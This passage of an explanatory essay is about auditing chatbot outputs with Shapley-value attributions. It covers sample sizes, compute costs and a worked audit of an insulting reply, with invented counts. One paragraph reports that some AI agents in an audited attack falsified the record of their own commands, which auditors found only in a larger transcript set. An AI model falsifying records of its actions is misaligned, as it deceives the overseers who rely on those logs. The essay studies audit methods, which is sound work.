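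Auditors need many replies to study rare harms when an interface returns text without probabilities. If a prompt leads to a dangerous reply one time in a thousand, a sample of 200 replies has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.0002 takes about 25,000 replies for each coalition. An auditor who has the probabilities can instead score one recorded reply with a single run per coalition.

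Long contexts increase the compute needed for each run, but they don't always make the method impractical. Suppose one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had 200,000 tokens of context when it decided to join. Dividing them into 50 passages and sampling 100 orders would take 4,900 runs of about 100,000 tokens each, or 490 million tokens. OpenAI at first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute and later 400 million, so the calculation would take about 12 minutes at the first rate and just over one minute at the second. Analysing one decision by each of the 700 attackers would take about 14 hours at the higher rate. Each passage would be 4,000 tokens long, so the auditor would have to divide the highest-scoring ones further. METR probably had the capacity for some of this work, but it lacked access to the main model, and an API budget for another model can't replace that access.

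The audited company can also influence the result by choosing the data. OpenAI set the dates that METR investigated and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report mentions every important redaction. OpenAI's staff also selected the first transcripts, roughly 285 of them, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR asked for more, and learned only from the larger set that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands. To check that the larger set was nearly complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. It found the exact action for 93 and identified a likely agent for six more.

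An auditor who calculates attributions should make a similar check and choose the settings. A company that wanted to keep blame off its persona instruction could measure similarity to the original reply, so that the date looked responsible, or keep the persona in every run, and every number it published would still be accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2022), who argue that after-the-fact explanations don't work when the parties have opposing interests, partly because so many different explanations are defensible. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing down the settings before seeing any scores and repeating the calculation with a different replacement for absent text.

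### An audit report for the insulting reply

Suppose the chatbot's owner gives an auditor full control of the prompt with the persona, the complaint and the date, and asks how to prevent more insults. The auditor can run all eight prompts. (The results below are invented.) The auditor first records the settings, which cover most of Nguyen's five-part specification:

| Item | Entry in the report |
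|---|---|
| Question | Would changing a line of this prompt have prevented the insult? Also, how does the credit divide among the lines? |
| Unit | Three whole lines: persona, complaint and date |
| Replacement | Delete the persona or date. Replace the complaint with "Hello", because the interface rejects empty messages |
| Score | The share of new replies that insult the customer, judged by a second model |
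| Check on the judge | A person read 100 replies and disagreed with three labels |
| Model | The version and sampling settings the company used for the original reply |
| Sample | 200 new replies to each of the eight prompts, or 1,600 in total |

The report then gives the raw counts, which allow someone else to redo the calculation or apply a different rule.

| Lines present | Insults in 200 replies |
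|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Persona | 0 |
| Complaint | 21 |
| Date | 0 |
| Persona and complaint | 179 |
| Persona and date | 1 |
| Complaint and date | 19 |
| All three | 181 |

Because the auditor ran every coalition, the only sampling error comes from the random replies. The standard error of a Shapley value is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \sqrt{\sum_S w_S^2\,\frac{\hat v(S)\,[1-\hat v(S)]}{200}}$$

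where w_S is the weight that v(S) has in the formula for feature i, which is 1/3 or 1/6 here, ignoring the sign. For the persona this comes to 0.011. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Line | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.40 (0.38 to 0.42) | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) |
| Complaint | 0.50 (0.48 to 0.52) | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.94) |
| Date | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |

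The date is the irrelevant feature, so both its scores should be zero, and they are consistent with that. The noise is far too small to explain the scores of the other two lines. The formula treats a count of zero as having no error, but with 0 insults in 200 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

The auditor also checks the result with new edits and new replies. This check matters more in a prompt with 50 lines, where the top-ranked line may have scored high partly by chance.

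| Fresh test | Insults in 200 replies |
|---|---|
| Persona deleted, new replies | 18 |
| Persona replaced with "You are a friendly customer-service agent" | 2 |
| Twenty other complaints, persona present | 164 |
| The same twenty complaints, persona deleted | 14 |

The last two tests use ten replies to each complaint. Replies to the same complaint tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should calculate the interval from the 20 per-complaint rates instead of treating all 200 replies as independent.

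The main finding could then read: "Deleting the persona line reduces the rate of insults in reply to this complaint from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, with a similar reduction for 20 other complaints." A manager who read only that the complaint received 55 per cent of the credit and the persona 44 per cent, which is equally accurate, might blame the customer and keep the persona. The Shapley values belong in the report because the company asked how the credit divides. If it had asked only how to prevent the insults, testing the full prompt and the three single deletions would have been enough.

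The report should also mention that, even without the persona, the chatbot insults about one in ten customers who complain. The date doesn't explain those insults, and the company can't stop customers from complaining. The friendly instruction nearly eliminated insults in replies to the original complaint, so the auditor would recommend testing it on the other 20 complaints before the company uses it.
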